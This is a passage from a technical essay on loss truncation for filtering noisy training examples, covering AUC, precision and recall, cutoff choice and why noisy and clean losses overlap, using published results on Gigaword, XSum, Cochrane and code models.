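The labelled examples stay out of the hot start because a model may memorise a wrong target after training on it several times, and its loss on that target will then be low. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, ranked examples by the loss of a fine-tuned model that had not trained on them. On classification data, this found wrong labels with a precision 15 to 28 percentage points higher than earlier methods. Loss truncation also ranks unseen examples during the first epoch. If the hot start lasts several epochs, the real run will rank examples the model has already trained on,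 so the held-out result will probably overstate how well loss identifies noisy examples. Labelling some examples that stay in the training data would show by how much.

Hand labels on real data matter because artificial noise is too easy to find. Chong and colleagues compared several kinds of wrong part-of-speech labels in a set of tweets. Random wrong labels had high and distinctive losses, while human annotators' mistakes had widely spread losses that overlapped much more with those of correct labels. They saw the same pattern in film reviews that crowd workers had confirmed were mislabeled. A test that corrupts good summaries with random words will therefore make the loss look like a better filter than it is.

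The test should also use the model the developer plans to train. Among the 13 language models that Chong and colleagues compared, those with lower task loss found wrong labels more precisely, so a result from a small substitute model may not carry over.

### The area under the ROC curve

Suppose ten labelled examples have losses of 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 8, 14 and 21, and the ones with losses of 4, 8, 14 and 21 are noisy. Each possible cutoff removes some share of the noisy examples and some share of the clean ones:

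| Examples dropped | Noisy examples removed | Clean examples removed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (losses 14 and 21) | 50% | 0% |
| 3 (losses of 8 and above) | 75% | 0% |
| 4 (losses of 6 and above) | 75% | 17% |
| 7 (losses of 4 and above) | 100% | 50% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of noisy examples removed against the share of clean examples removed at every cutoff. The area under it (AUC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen noisy example has a higher loss than a randomly chosen clean one, counting a tie as half. Here there are 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of one noisy and one clean example, and the noisy example has the higher loss in 21 of them, so the AUC is 21/24 = 0.875.

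An AUC of 1 means some cutoff separates the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 means dropping the highest-loss examples is no better overall than dropping examples at random. Below 0.5, truncation would tend to remove clean examples first. The calculation depends on which group is set as the positive class, the one expected to have higher scores. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025), which tests a way of finding mislabelled images, makes the mislabelled ones the positive class. Making the clean examples the positive class here would turn 0.875 into 0.125.

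Suppose 35 percent of a dataset is noisy, truncation drops the 20 percent of examples with the highest loss, and the losses of noisy and clean examples follow bell-shaped distributions with the same spread. A perfect ranking would lower the noise rate to 19 percent. An AUC of 0.84 would lower it to 24 percent, and an AUC of 0.6 would lower it only to 32 percent, which hardly justifies dropping the clean examples.

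With 300 labels, of which 105 are noisy, a measured AUC of 0.75 has a margin of error of about 0.06. If only 5 percent of the data are noisy, a sample of 300 contains about 15 noisy examples, and the margin grows to about 0.15. In that case the developer should label more examples before trusting the result.

Wrong noisy/clean labels move the AUC towards 0.5. If 30 percent of the examples labelled noisy are really clean, and 10 percent of those labelled clean are really noisy, a true AUC of 0.85 will measure as about 0.71. Having two people label the same examples shows whether the labelling rules are clear enough. When Chong and colleagues added checks against careless crowd workers, a standard measure of agreement (0 for chance, 1 for perfect) rose from 0.13 to 0.46 on film reviews and from 0.01 to 0.56 on product reviews.

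### Why a significance test is not enough

The Mann–Whitney test, a common way to compare two groups of losses, counts the same pairs as the AUC. Its p-value is the probability of a count at least as high if both groups' losses came from the same distribution. With enough data, even a tiny difference is statistically significant. For 105 noisy and 195 clean examples, an AUC of 0.56 is significant at the 5 percent level in a one-sided test. For 100,000 examples in each group, an AUC of 0.503 is significant, although a filter that weak would be useless. Dividing the test's pair count by the total number of pairs gives the AUC, so anyone who has run the test can report both the AUC and the p-value.

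The AUC can also mislead when noise is rare. In *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022) planted errors in XSum by changing names in the summaries, then tried to find the altered summaries. One change, from "Wales" to "Scotland", affected 1,881 summaries, or 0.9 percent of the data. A text-search method reached an AUC of 0.82 on these errors, but its area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on what share of the flagged examples are noisy, was only 0.08.

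When clean examples far outnumber noisy ones, a cutoff can remove most of the noisy examples and still drop mostly clean data. Suppose 100 of 10,000 examples are noisy, and a cutoff removes 80 percent of the noisy ones and 20 percent of the clean ones. It drops 80 noisy examples and 1,980 clean ones, so 96 percent of the dropped examples are clean. When noise is rare, the developer should therefore also report the share of dropped examples that are noisy at the planned drop fraction.

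Some researchers instead report the overlap of the two histograms, meaning the area they share. *Rethinking Noise-Robust Training for Frozen Vision Foundation Models* (2026) trained a small image classifier on top of a large model with fixed weights, and found overlaps of 53 to 61 percent between correct and wrong labels. The paper concludes that ranking by loss cannot reliably separate them. Overlaps this large do rule out a clean separation, but the loss could still be useful. If both histograms were bell-shaped with the same spread, the overlaps would correspond to AUCs of about 0.81 and 0.76. The paper also cites overlaps of 20 to 30 percent when training adjusts the large model too, which is another reason to test with the planned fine-tuning method.

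### Gigaword headlines

Kang and Hashimoto ran an early version of this test on their 300 hand-labelled headlines. The 35 percent that needed facts missing from the article had an average loss of 34.3 under an ordinarily trained model, against 20.5 for the rest. One headline in the first group gives "Thursday" as the day Microsoft's software upgrade will be available, but the article does not mention a day.

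More than 80 percent of the headlines with a loss above 40 needed new facts. This is strong evidence that the highest-loss headlines are mostly noisy, but Kang and Hashimoto do not report an AUC or the share of headlines with a loss above 40.

The published numbers allow a rough estimate of the AUC. If both groups had bell-shaped losses with a standard deviation of 10, then 12 percent of all headlines would have a loss above 40, and 86 percent of those would be noisy, which fits the reported figure. The AUC would be about 0.84. With a standard deviation much above 11, less than 80 percent of the headlines with a loss above 40 would be noisy. Under these assumptions, the AUC was probably above 0.8, which is good. The two histograms would still overlap by about half their area, and 72 percent of the noisy headlines would have a loss below 40.

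Some of the gap may come from length, because these losses are sums over tokens. If the headlines with new facts were 20 percent longer than the others and had the same loss per token, their average loss would be 24.6, which would explain about 30 percent of the gap between 20.5 and 34.3. Kang and Hashimoto do not report the lengths. A developer can check for this by computing the AUC with the number of tokens in place of the loss. If the AUC is about the same, the loss adds little information beyond length.

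The labels also don't separate false content from unusual style. For example, Kang and Hashimoto counted the headline "Milk on Her Lip Shalala Raises Eyebrows" as needing new facts. The article is about the US politician Donna Shalala wearing a moustache to promote public health, and it doesn't mention milk. But the headline is also a joke, and jokes are hard to predict, so the high loss on such headlines may come as much from their style as from false content.

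Li and colleagues later labelled the same 300 headlines token by token, marking tokens as noisy if the article did not support them and as clean otherwise. They plotted the losses from a pretrained BART-large, a language model from 2019, and the histograms for noisy and clean tokens overlapped considerably. They used the plot to argue for a different measure of noise, the error norm, which gave less overlap.

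This is compatible with the gap between whole headlines, because a clean headline contains some tokens that are hard to predict, such as its first word. Single tokens from the two groups can therefore have similar losses even when the totals differ. The two comparisons also used different models. Still, the plot suggests that a token-level loss cutoff would remove many good words from these headlines.

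### Five summarization and simplification datasets

Flores and Cohan tested whether noisy examples have higher loss on three datasets of simplified text (MedEasi, ASSET and Cochrane, which contains medical summaries) and two datasets of news summaries (CNN/DailyMail and XSum).

They labelled these examples automatically, using software for recognising names to find the proper nouns, dates and numbers in each input and target, plus medical conditions in the two medical datasets. An example counted as noisy if its target contained any of these items that were absent from the input.

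This label is easy to compute but crude. It flags an XSum summary for placing a fire in Belfast, because the article names only a hotel and its street, although a local reader would know the city. It also misses contradictions, omissions and correct names used in false statements. Flores and Cohan tried GPT-4 instead, but it missed errors such as the unsupported dates in the Cochrane summaries. Current models are much stronger, so one could probably draft the labels, though a developer should check a sample by hand.

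The share of noisy targets also differs between the test and training data. Flores and Cohan checked 100 test targets per dataset. In a separate experiment, they removed every flagged example from the training data, so the share flagged there can be calculated from the number left.

| Dataset | Flagged in 100 test targets | Flagged in training data |
|---|---|---|
| Cochrane | 68% | 93% |
| MedEasi | 80% | 39% |
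| ASSET | 14% | 9% |
| CNN/DailyMail | 74% | 35% |
| XSum | 83% | 46% |

For Cochrane, one cause is that the software had mistaken common words such as "disease" and "operation" for medical conditions, and they removed these words from the test sample by hand. They do not explain the other differences. If the loss comparison used the uncorrected check, many of the "noisy" Cochrane summaries were actually clean, and the measured loss gap is smaller than the true one.

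Flores and Cohan found no significant difference in loss between noisy and clean examples before fine-tuning. The table gives the average losses after one epoch of ordinary training, by which point most of their models had converged.

| Dataset | Noisy | Clean | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane | 0.651 | 0.437 | 0.214 | 1.5 |
| MedEasi | 0.080 | 0.032 | 0.048 | 2.5 |
| ASSET | 0.055 | 0.034 | 0.021 | 1.6 |
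| CNN/DailyMail | 0.134 | 0.112 | 0.022 | 1.2 |
| XSum | 0.049 | 0.043 | 0.006 | 1.1 |

All five differences were significant in a one-sided Mann–Whitney test, including the 0.006 difference on XSum. But the histograms overlap heavily, and Flores and Cohan do not report AUCs.

Differences in average loss are hard to compare across datasets because the losses are on different scales. The ratios are easier to compare, and those for ASSET and MedEasi are close to or above the 1.7 for the Gigaword headlines. But a high ratio doesn't guarantee that the two groups separate cleanly, because a few very high losses can raise one group's average while most of its losses still overlap with the other group's.

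### A possible problem with the averages

The losses before fine-tuning look wrong. BART chooses among about 50,000 tokens, so random guessing would give an average loss of 10.8 per token. The averages on MedEasi, ASSET and CNN/DailyMail were between 10.8 and 11.2, no better than guessing. The average on XSum was 19.2, which is much worse.

Flores and Cohan also split the losses by type of token. Before fine-tuning, names, dates and numbers had average losses between 0.6 and 2.9, which is plausible for a pretrained model, while all other tokens averaged between 8.6 and 19. The most likely explanation is that the other tokens include padding, which a pretrained model has usually never had to predict but can learn to predict almost perfectly within one epoch. This would also explain why the averages fell as low as 0.03 after fine-tuning.

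Flores and Cohan do not describe how they handled padding, so this is only an inference. If it is correct, the example-level losses partly reflect how short each target is, and the lack of any difference before fine-tuning is partly an artefact. Averaging only over the real target tokens might or might not show a clearer gap in the same data.

### Losses on names, dates and numbers

The token-level figures avoid most of this problem because padding is never a name or a number. The table compares the average losses, after one epoch, of entities in noisy targets that the input supports and those it doesn't. Entities are the names, dates, numbers and medical conditions that the software looks for.

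| Dataset | Unsupported entities | Supported entities | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane | 1.59 | 0.33 | 1.26 |
| MedEasi | 2.07 | 0.44 | 1.63 |
| ASSET | 3.39 | 0.30 | 3.09 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 1.84 | 1.45 | 0.40 |
| XSum | 0.95 | 1.35 | −0.41 |

On Cochrane, MedEasi and ASSET, an invented name or number had four to eleven times the loss of a supported one. These gaps are far larger than those between whole examples, because most of a target consists of other words and a few high-loss tokens have little effect on its average. The gaps remain when invented entities are compared with supported entities in clean targets, whose average loss was between 0.23 and 0.83 on these datasets.

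The gap in loss between unsupported and supported entities was smaller on CNN/DailyMail, where supported entities were also hard to predict. On XSum, unsupported entities had a lower loss than supported ones, so a filter based on entity loss would tend to keep the unsupported entities and remove the supported ones.

Entity losses also differed before fine-tuning. In Cochrane, unsupported entities had an average loss of 2.45, compared with 0.60 for supported ones, and MedEasi and ASSET showed similar gaps. A pretrained model's entity losses may therefore help identify some invented facts without a hot start, even though its example-level losses did not.

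The XSum result is probably due to the base model. Flores and Cohan started from BART-Large-XSUM, a version of BART that, as its name implies, had already trained on XSum. It had many epochs to learn which names BBC summaries tend to add, so those names no longer have high loss.

Results from Goyal and colleagues support this explanation. They fine-tuned a BART-large that had not already been trained on XSum, and it generally gave unsupported tokens in XSum summaries lower probability than supported ones. In their example, a story about a suspect package at the office of a Belfast politician, the model soon learned to predict "package", which is in the article, but learned "Party", which is not, only later and with less confidence. They illustrate the pattern but don't give averages, so the comparison is qualitative.

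### Why the two groups reached different conclusions

The two results can both be right about the same data because they partly answer different questions. Kang and Hashimoto's figure of 80 percent covers only examples with a loss above 40, the extreme end of the ranking, while Flores and Cohan looked for a cutoff that would separate noisy examples from clean ones. On the rough estimate above, the losses of noisy and clean headlines overlap by about half even in Gigaword, and most of the noisy headlines would fall below a cutoff of 40 and be kept.

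The experiments also differed in almost every other respect:

| | Kang and Hashimoto | Flores and Cohan |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Headlines | From single sentences to long medical summaries |
| Noise labels | By hand | Automatic check for unsupported entities |
| Model | Small recurrent network, trained from scratch | Pretrained BART, already trained on XSum |
| Training before the measurement | Full ordinary training | One epoch |
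| Example-level loss | Sum over tokens | Probably a mean, perhaps including padding |

Several of these differences favour finding a loss gap in the headlines. One invented word makes up a larger part of a headline than of a long summary, and summing the loss raises the total for headlines that are longer because they add facts. Hand labels also mix up noisy and clean examples less often than an automatic check does. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so we can't tell from the published results how much each contributed.

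The type of model may matter most for anyone fine-tuning today. A small network trained only on Gigaword has learned little beyond its articles, so its loss is likely to be high on a fact from outside them. A large pretrained model may have already learned the missing fact, or its pretraining data may have included the dataset itself, as was the case for BART-Large-XSUM. The model's loss on a noisy target can then be low from the start, so a published gap measured with an older model is weak evidence of the same gap in a new one.

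## Setting one cutoff when the losses overlap

Before the real run, a developer with a sample labelled as clean or noisy can estimate how many clean examples a cutoff will drop and how many noisy ones it will keep.

### Precision and recall

A cutoff treats every example with a higher loss as noisy. Its precision is the share of dropped examples that are noisy, and its recall is the share of noisy examples that it drops.

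Suppose 350 of 1,000 examples are noisy and a cutoff drops 200, of which 150 are noisy. Its precision is 150/200 = 75 percent and its recall is 150/350 = 43 percent. The 800 kept examples still include 200 noisy ones, so the noise rate falls from 35 to 25 percent. The cutoff also drops 50 of the 650 clean examples, or 8 percent.

Precision and recall count the same 150 examples, so each follows from the other once the noise rate n and the drop fraction c are known:

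precision × c = recall × n

noise rate of the kept data = n × (1 − recall) / (1 − c)

share of clean examples lost = c × (1 − precision) / (1 − n)

Dropping examples at random gives a precision of n and a recall of c, so these are the baselines for judging a cutoff. A precision of 75 percent is good when 35 percent of the data are noisy, but it would be worse than random on a dataset as noisy as the XSum test sample, where the automatic check flagged 83 of 100 targets.

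### Two bell curves

A simple model shows how the result depends on the gap in loss. Let 20 percent of the examples be noisy, and let the clean and noisy losses each follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with the same standard deviation. Measure losses in standard deviations, with the clean mean at 0 and the noisy mean at d. The cutoff t that drops 20 percent of the data then solves

0.8 × Q(t) + 0.2 × Q(t − d) = 0.2

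where Q(x) is the share of a standard normal curve above x. For d = 1, the solution is t = 1.10. Above that point lie 13.5 percent of the clean examples and 46 percent of the noisy ones, and 0.8 × 13.5 + 0.2 × 46 is 20.

| Distance between means, d | Noisy examples dropped | Clean examples dropped | Noise rate of kept data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 87% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 71% | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| 1 | 46% | 13.5% | 13.5% |
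| 0.5 | 32% | 17% | 17% |
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The last two columns match because c equals the noise rate, so truncation drops one clean example for every noisy example it keeps. Precision equals recall for the same reason.

At d = 1, the AUC is 0.76, but 54 percent of the dropped examples are clean. At d = 0.5, truncation discards a fifth of the data and lowers the noise rate only from 20 to 17 percent.

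### Moving the cutoff

A different cutoff doesn't remove the overlap. The table keeps d = 1 and 20 percent noise and changes only the drop fraction.

| Drop fraction | Precision | Noisy examples dropped | Clean examples dropped | Noise rate of kept data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 16% | 2.3% | 17.7% |
| 10% | 55% | 28% | 5.6% | 16.1% |
| 20% | 46% | 46% | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| 40% | 35% | 71% | 32% | 9.8% |
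| 60% | 29% | 86% | 53% | 6.9% |

Each step down the table removes more noise but also more clean data. Raising the drop fraction from 20 to 60 percent roughly halves the noise rate but increases the share of clean examples lost from 13.5 to 53 percent.

The best row depends on how much harm training on a noisy example does compared with the benefit of training on a clean one. In this model, the odds that an example is noisy are 0.25 × e^(loss − 0.5), so an example is more likely to be noisy than clean only if its loss is above 1.89, which is true of the top 6 percent of the data. Of the examples between the top 6 and the top 20 percent, 61 percent are clean, so dropping them makes sense only if the harm is greater than the benefit. A drop fraction of 20 percent is optimal if the harm is about 2.2 times the benefit, and 60 percent if it is about 7 times. With d = 3, examples in the top 19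 percent are more likely to be noisy than clean, so a drop fraction close to the noise rate is right even if the harm and benefit are equal.

*Beyond Small-Loss* (Li and Wang, 2026), the medical-image study that is the source of the overlaps of 53 to 61 percent, measured the same trade-off on real losses. The figures here are converted from its precision and recall for the kept examples. In one test, Li and Wang switched 40 percent of the labels to a similar-looking class. Dropping about 40 percent of the images by loss left 32 percent of the kept labels wrong and removed 32 percent of the correctly labelled images. Dropping 59 percent left 18 percent of the kept labels wrong and removed 44 percent of the correctly labelled images. When the wrong labels were random classes instead, dropping 61 percent left only 5 percent of the kept labels wrong.

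Developers cannot tell from the losses alone how much harm the noise does, so they usually train models at several cutoffs and compare them. In *How Much Noise Can BERT Handle?*, Khallaf and Sharoff (2026) did this for a classifier that judges whether a sentence is too difficult for a children's encyclopedia. They tried keeping the lowest-loss 10 to 90 percent of sentences and settled on 75 percent. On English data, this filter raised the classifier's own test AUC from 0.52 to 0.83. On a larger French dataset, the unfiltered model already scored 0.92, and filtering did not change the score.

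The English gain is weak evidence about the 75 percent setting. Another of their filters removed less than 1 percent of the English sentences and raised the score to 0.92, so something other than the amount of noise removed probably affected the scores.

Their filter ranked all the data in each of five epochs and removed only the sentences that were above the cutoff every time. In each epoch, 25 percent of the sentences were above the cutoff, but only 7 percent of the English ones were above it in all five. The others were above it in only some epochs, so a ranking from a single epoch would have dropped many sentences that another epoch would have kept. The French ranking was more stable, with 19 percent of sentences above the cutoff in every epoch.

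### Matching the drop fraction to the noise rate

Even if the loss ranked every noisy example above every clean one, the drop fraction c could still be wrong. If c is smaller than the noise rate n, the kept data have a noise rate of at least (n − c)/(1 − c). If c is larger than n, truncation drops at least (c − n)/(1 − n) of the clean examples.

The table applies these limits to the noise rates that Flores and Cohan found in 100 test targets per dataset. It uses drop fractions of 20 and 80 percent, the two possible readings of their "80% truncate rate".

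| Dataset | Noise rate | Noise left, c = 0.2 | Clean lost, c = 0.2 | Noise left, c = 0.8 | Clean lost, c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSET | 14% | 0% | 7% | 0% | 77% |
| Cochrane | 68% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 38% |
| CNN/DailyMail | 74% | 68% | 0% | 0% | 23% |
| MedEasi | 80% | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| XSum | 83% | 79% | 0% | 15% | 0% |

No single drop fraction suits all five datasets. Dropping 20 percent is reasonable for ASSET but leaves most of the kept targets noisy in the other four. Dropping 80 percent suits MedEasi, though it would leave only about 280 training examples there. In ASSET, it would discard three quarters of the clean data.

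Flores and Cohan attribute the limited effect of truncation to the overlap in losses. But if they dropped 20 percent of examples (c = 0.2), that was too few to remove all the noise from four of the datasets. Truncation filters the training data, where they found lower noise rates for MedEasi, CNN/DailyMail and XSum. Even at those rates, a perfect ranking would leave between 18 and 32 percent noise in those three datasets, and more than 90 percent in Cochrane.

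Kang and Hashimoto's headlines have the opposite problem. At c = 0.6, precision cannot exceed 58 percent, and even a perfect ranking would lose 38 percent of the clean headlines. Under the previous section's rough normal estimate, with a standard deviation of 10, truncation would drop 89 percent of the noisy headlines and 44 percent of the clean ones, leaving a noise rate of about 10 percent. The large drop fraction therefore accounts for most of the lost clean headlines, and the overlap adds only about six percentage points. With c = 0.35, truncation would drop 18 percent of the clean headlines and leave a noise rate of 18 percent.

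The noise rate is a sensible starting value for c. The value should be lower if the AUC is weak, because few examples are then more likely to be noisy than clean, and higher if noise is especially harmful. The estimated noise rate is also uncertain. With 100 labels and a measured rate of 68 percent, the true rate could plausibly be between 59 and 77 percent. With 300 labels and a measured rate of 35 percent, it could be between about 30 and 40 percent.

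The drop fraction can rise gradually instead of jumping to its final value when the hot start ends. In *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels*, Xia, Liu and colleagues (2021) raise it linearly from zero to a fixed value over the first epochs. Networks tend to learn clean labels before memorising wrong ones, so this schedule makes the filter strict as memorising begins. Khallaf and Sharoff used a similar schedule, from 0 to 30 percent, in a method where two models choose each other's training data. A gradual increase does less damage if the early ranking is poor, but the final value still has to be chosen.

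### A quantile with a floor

A quantile cutoff adjusts to the scale of the losses, which is convenient because losses differ between tasks and fall during training. But it removes the same fraction of examples even when the data is clean.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* avoids this by never letting its filter's cutoff fall below a fixed floor. The paper applies the filter to movements that human operators made when they took over from a robot.

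The model gradually turns random numbers into robot commands, and its loss is the squared error in the direction it predicts for each step, not NLL. A floor from that system would therefore mean nothing for text. The paper's ablations also vary other parts of the system, so they don't show how much the floor alone helps.

For a text model, a developer could set the floor from the labelled sample, for example at the 95th percentile of the clean examples' losses after the hot start, which is 1.64 in the normal model. On entirely clean data, the 0.8 quantile is 0.84, so the floor becomes the cutoff and truncation drops 5 percent of the examples instead of 20.

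When the data contains noise, this protection also keeps more of the noisy examples. With 20 percent noise and d = 1, the quantile is 1.10, so the floor is again the cutoff. Truncation then drops 9 percent of the data with a precision of 56 percent, but it removes only 26 percent of the noisy examples, compared with 46 percent without the floor.

A floor set early in training also becomes too high as the losses fall. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned CodeBERT, a small model pretrained on code, after replacing 5 percent of its target summaries with random tokens. The average loss on those summaries fell from 4.61 in the second epoch to 4.00 in the tenth, while the average on the others fell from 3.42 to 2.05. A floor of 4.5, chosen in the second epoch, would have been above the average loss on the noisy summaries from the third epoch on. Recomputing the floor from the labelled clean examples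 after each epoch avoids this, as long as those examples stay out of training.

### Estimating the cutoff from unlabelled losses

Researchers in image classification often set the cutoff without any labelled sample. They treat the losses as a mixture of two groups:

density of a loss = (1 − n) × clean curve + n × noisy curve

A standard algorithm, expectation–maximisation, finds the curves and the noise rate n together:

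1. Guess a mean and a spread for each curve, and a value for n.
2. For each example, compute the probability that its loss came from the noisy curve.
3. Recompute the means, the spreads and n, weighting each example by its probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The natural cutoff is the loss at which the probability reaches one half, so there is no need to choose c. With 20 percent noise and d = 3, a correct fit would put the cutoff at 1.96 and drop 19 percent of the data. The average of the probabilities estimates the noise rate, and the survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes updating this estimate after every epoch.

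*Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction* (2019) bases this approach on the observation that networks take longer to learn random labels than correct ones, so the losses of the two groups separate early in training. Normal curves fitted poorly because the clean losses pile up near zero and trail off to the right. Beta curves, which can be skewed, fitted better, but they require losses rescaled to between 0 and 1. *Towards Robustness to Label Noise in Text Classification via Noise Modeling* (2021) fits the same kind of mixture to the losses of text classifiers after a few warm-up epochs.

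Timing matters, as it does for the hot start, because the two groups' losses merge once the classifier memorises the wrong labels. The 2020 survey describes separating the two groups by each example's total loss over all the epochs so far, because the totals stay apart after the current losses have merged.

Fitting two curves also provides no separate category for hard examples. *Reliable Mislabel Detection for Video Capsule Endoscopy Data* (2026), which uses images from a camera that patients swallow, fits three curves and assigns the middle one to correct but difficult images. The method labels the curves only by the order of their means, so it would count noisy examples with moderate losses as difficult.

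Zhao and colleagues used mixture fitting when fine-tuning code models. They chose the number of curves with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises each extra parameter. For code summarization, they began dropping examples after three epochs. The table gives BLEU scores for their three larger models with and without the filter.

| Model | Two peaks in the losses? | No added noise: ordinary | No added noise: filtered | 15% noise: ordinary | 15% noise: filtered |
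|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | Yes | 14.82 | 12.35 | 11.45 | 11.24 |
| StarCoder2-7B | Not clearly | 14.66 | 14.46 | 13.60 | 14.49 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Not clearly | 10.94 | 12.01 | 2.66 | 9.51 |

The filter lowered CodeLlama's score at every noise level, even though CodeLlama's losses had two clear peaks. The largest drop came with no added noise, probably because the filter discarded hard but correct summaries. Qwen2.5-Coder gained most, although its losses had no clear second peak. Its high-loss tail may have contained enough of the random-token summaries for even a crude cutoff to help. Two clear peaks are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the filter to improve a model, at least when the noise is as crude as random tokens.

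### When the histogram has one peak

A histogram of mixed clean and noisy losses can have only one peak. With 20 percent noise and equal spreads, a second peak doesn't appear until the means are about 3 standard deviations apart, and even then it is barely visible. At distances of 1 standard deviation or less, where truncation works poorly, the histogram has one peak and a slightly heavier right side.

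The fit then depends on the exact shape of that hump. A second normal curve adds three parameters, so with 10,000 examples BIC favors it only if the log-likelihood rises by about 14. At d = 1, the mixture is so close to a single normal curve that the expected rise is only about 5. BIC would therefore choose one curve and miss the noisy group, even though it makes up a fifth of the examples. By the same calculation, detecting that group would take about 30,000 examples if each group's losses were perfectly normal.

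Real losses cause the opposite error too. If clean losses have a long right tail, two normal curves fit them better than one, so BIC will select two even when every example is clean. The second curve then covers the hardest clean examples, and truncation drops them as noise.

Placing the cutoff at the dip between two peaks is no safer when the peaks are unclear. Khallaf and Sharoff placed a cutoff this way on scores from a mixture fitted to sentence embeddings (the lists of numbers a model uses to represent sentences) instead of to losses. With BERT's embeddings, the method flagged 0.8 percent of the English sentences and 49 percent of the French ones. With a related model's embeddings, it flagged 10 percent of the English and 15 percent of the French. Their other methods disagreed as widely, and one flagged 43 percent of the English data. The share of noise in a dataset doesn't depend on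 the detector, so most of these figures must be wrong.

The developer can check the fit against a labelled sample. If the fit estimates 10 percent noise but 35 percent of the sample is labelled noisy, the two fitted curves do not correspond to clean and noisy examples, and the developer should set c from the labels instead.

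## Why noisy and clean examples can have the same loss

Noisy and clean losses can overlap for several reasons, and more than one can apply to the same dataset. Some causes lower the loss of noisy examples, and others raise the loss of clean ones. The overlap also changes during training, partly because of truncation itself. Changing the cutoff helps with almost none of these causes, so it is important to know which one is present, and a developer can often find out from a labelled sample.

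### A few wrong words in a long target

Suppose a summary has 20 tokens, of which 17 have an average loss of 1 and three wrong ones have a loss of 4. Its mean loss is 1.45, compared with 1.0 for a similar summary with no errors. Clean summaries can easily differ from each other by more than that, because most words are easy to predict and a few are very hard. If the losses of single tokens have a standard deviation of 2.5, the mean losses of clean 20-token summaries have a standard deviation of about 0.56. The AUC for separating noisy from clean summaries by mean loss is then only about 0.72, even though each wrong token has four times the average loss of a correct one.

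The same three wrong tokens in a 200-token summary raise the mean loss by 0.045, against a standard deviation of 0.18 for clean summaries, and the AUC falls to 0.57. Summing the losses doesn't help, because the wrong tokens add 9 to the total at either length, while the standard deviation of clean totals grows from 11 to 35. These figures assume that token losses vary independently. In real data, some articles are harder to summarise throughout, which spreads the clean losses further.

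Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned BART on XSum for 10,000 steps. In one version, the second half of training excluded the half of the summaries with the highest mean loss. According to an automatic factuality checker, this model made as many factual errors as one trained without truncation. The researchers suggest that a 20-word summary may contain only three or four wrong words, so the correct words dilute their effect on the mean loss. Dropping individual high-loss tokens instead did reduce the errors.

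The drop fraction may have contributed to the lack of improvement. Goyal and colleagues cite an estimate that about 70 percent of XSum's training summaries contain unsupported content, so after dropping half of them, at least 40 percent of the rest would still be noisy. But a good ranking would have removed a lot of noise, so the lack of any improvement suggests that the ranking was poor.

Flores and Cohan's loss measurements fit this explanation. After one epoch, the average loss of noisy examples was within 0.02 of the average for ordinary words on all five of their datasets.

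A developer can check for dilution by marking the wrong words in the labelled noisy targets and comparing their losses with those of the other words. If the wrong words have much higher loss but the example-level AUC is close to 0.5, dilution is the likely cause of the low AUC. If so, the AUC should also be higher for short targets than for long ones.

### Noise that the model can predict

The wrong words themselves can have low loss if the same kind of error occurs in many targets. The stock sentence in the Cochrane medical summaries, "The evidence is current to September 2015", is an extreme case. Suppose half of the summaries contain it, the months are equally common and there are five equally common years. A model that has learned this pattern has a loss of 0.69 at the start of the sentence, 2.48 on the month, 1.61 on the year and almost none on the fixed words, for a total of about 4.8.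 A summary without the sentence also has a loss of 0.69 where the sentence could have started, so the invented date adds only about 4.1.

That is about 0.5 per token over the sentence's eight or so tokens. If the rest of the summary has a mean loss of 0.62, adding the sentence lowers the mean slightly. The summary with the invented date would then rank lower by mean loss than an otherwise identical one without that sentence.

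Even an error that occurs only once becomes partly predictable after its first token, because during training the model predicts each token from the actual earlier tokens of the target, including the wrong ones. In an XSum example from Goyal and colleagues, the summary describes the rugby player Jack Lam as a "Bristol flanker" with a new "two-year contract", but the article supports neither his position nor the contract's length. Their token-level cutoff removed "flank" but kept "er", which is easy to predict once "flank" is given. It also removed "two" and kept "year". A wrong fact four tokens long may therefore have only one or two tokens with high loss.

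Evidence from another task shows that models learn plausible errors more easily than random ones. Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024), in *NoiseBench*, trained models to mark the names of people, places and organisations in 5,885 news sentences. They used six versions of the labels with real errors, made by experts, crowd workers, automatic rules or a language model. For each version, they also generated artificial errors that confused the same types of name about as often as the real errors did. For example, a crowd worker labelled "Swiss" as a location, and one of the artificial errors labelled "Grand Prix" as a location.

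With correct training labels, the model scored 94.0 on a clean test set. It scored 89.8 when about 5.5 percent of the labels contained experts' errors, and 93.7 with a similar amount of artificial errors. The model learned the experts' errors but largely not the artificial ones. On average, real errors lowered scores by 2.5 points more than artificial errors did, although artificial errors lowered them more when the labels were made by simple rules.

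In image classification, *Rethinking Noise-Robust Training for Frozen Vision Foundation Models* found that the losses of correctly and wrongly labeled examples overlapped more as the wrong labels became more numerous or more systematic.

Predictable noise appears among the examples with the lowest losses. A developer can read the noisy examples there, look for recurring wording, and count how often the inputs support it. In these examples, the wrong words have about the same loss as the other words, whereas under dilution their loss is clearly higher.

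### Clean examples that are hard

A clean example can be hard for the model because its subject is rare, its wording is unusual or several answers seem plausible. Forouzesh and Thiran (2023), in *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples*, tested whether loss separates these examples from noisy ones. They divided 200 classes of small images into groups with five levels of difficulty and five levels of label noise, varying the two independently. In the noisiest group, they gave 40 percent of the images a randomly chosen label.

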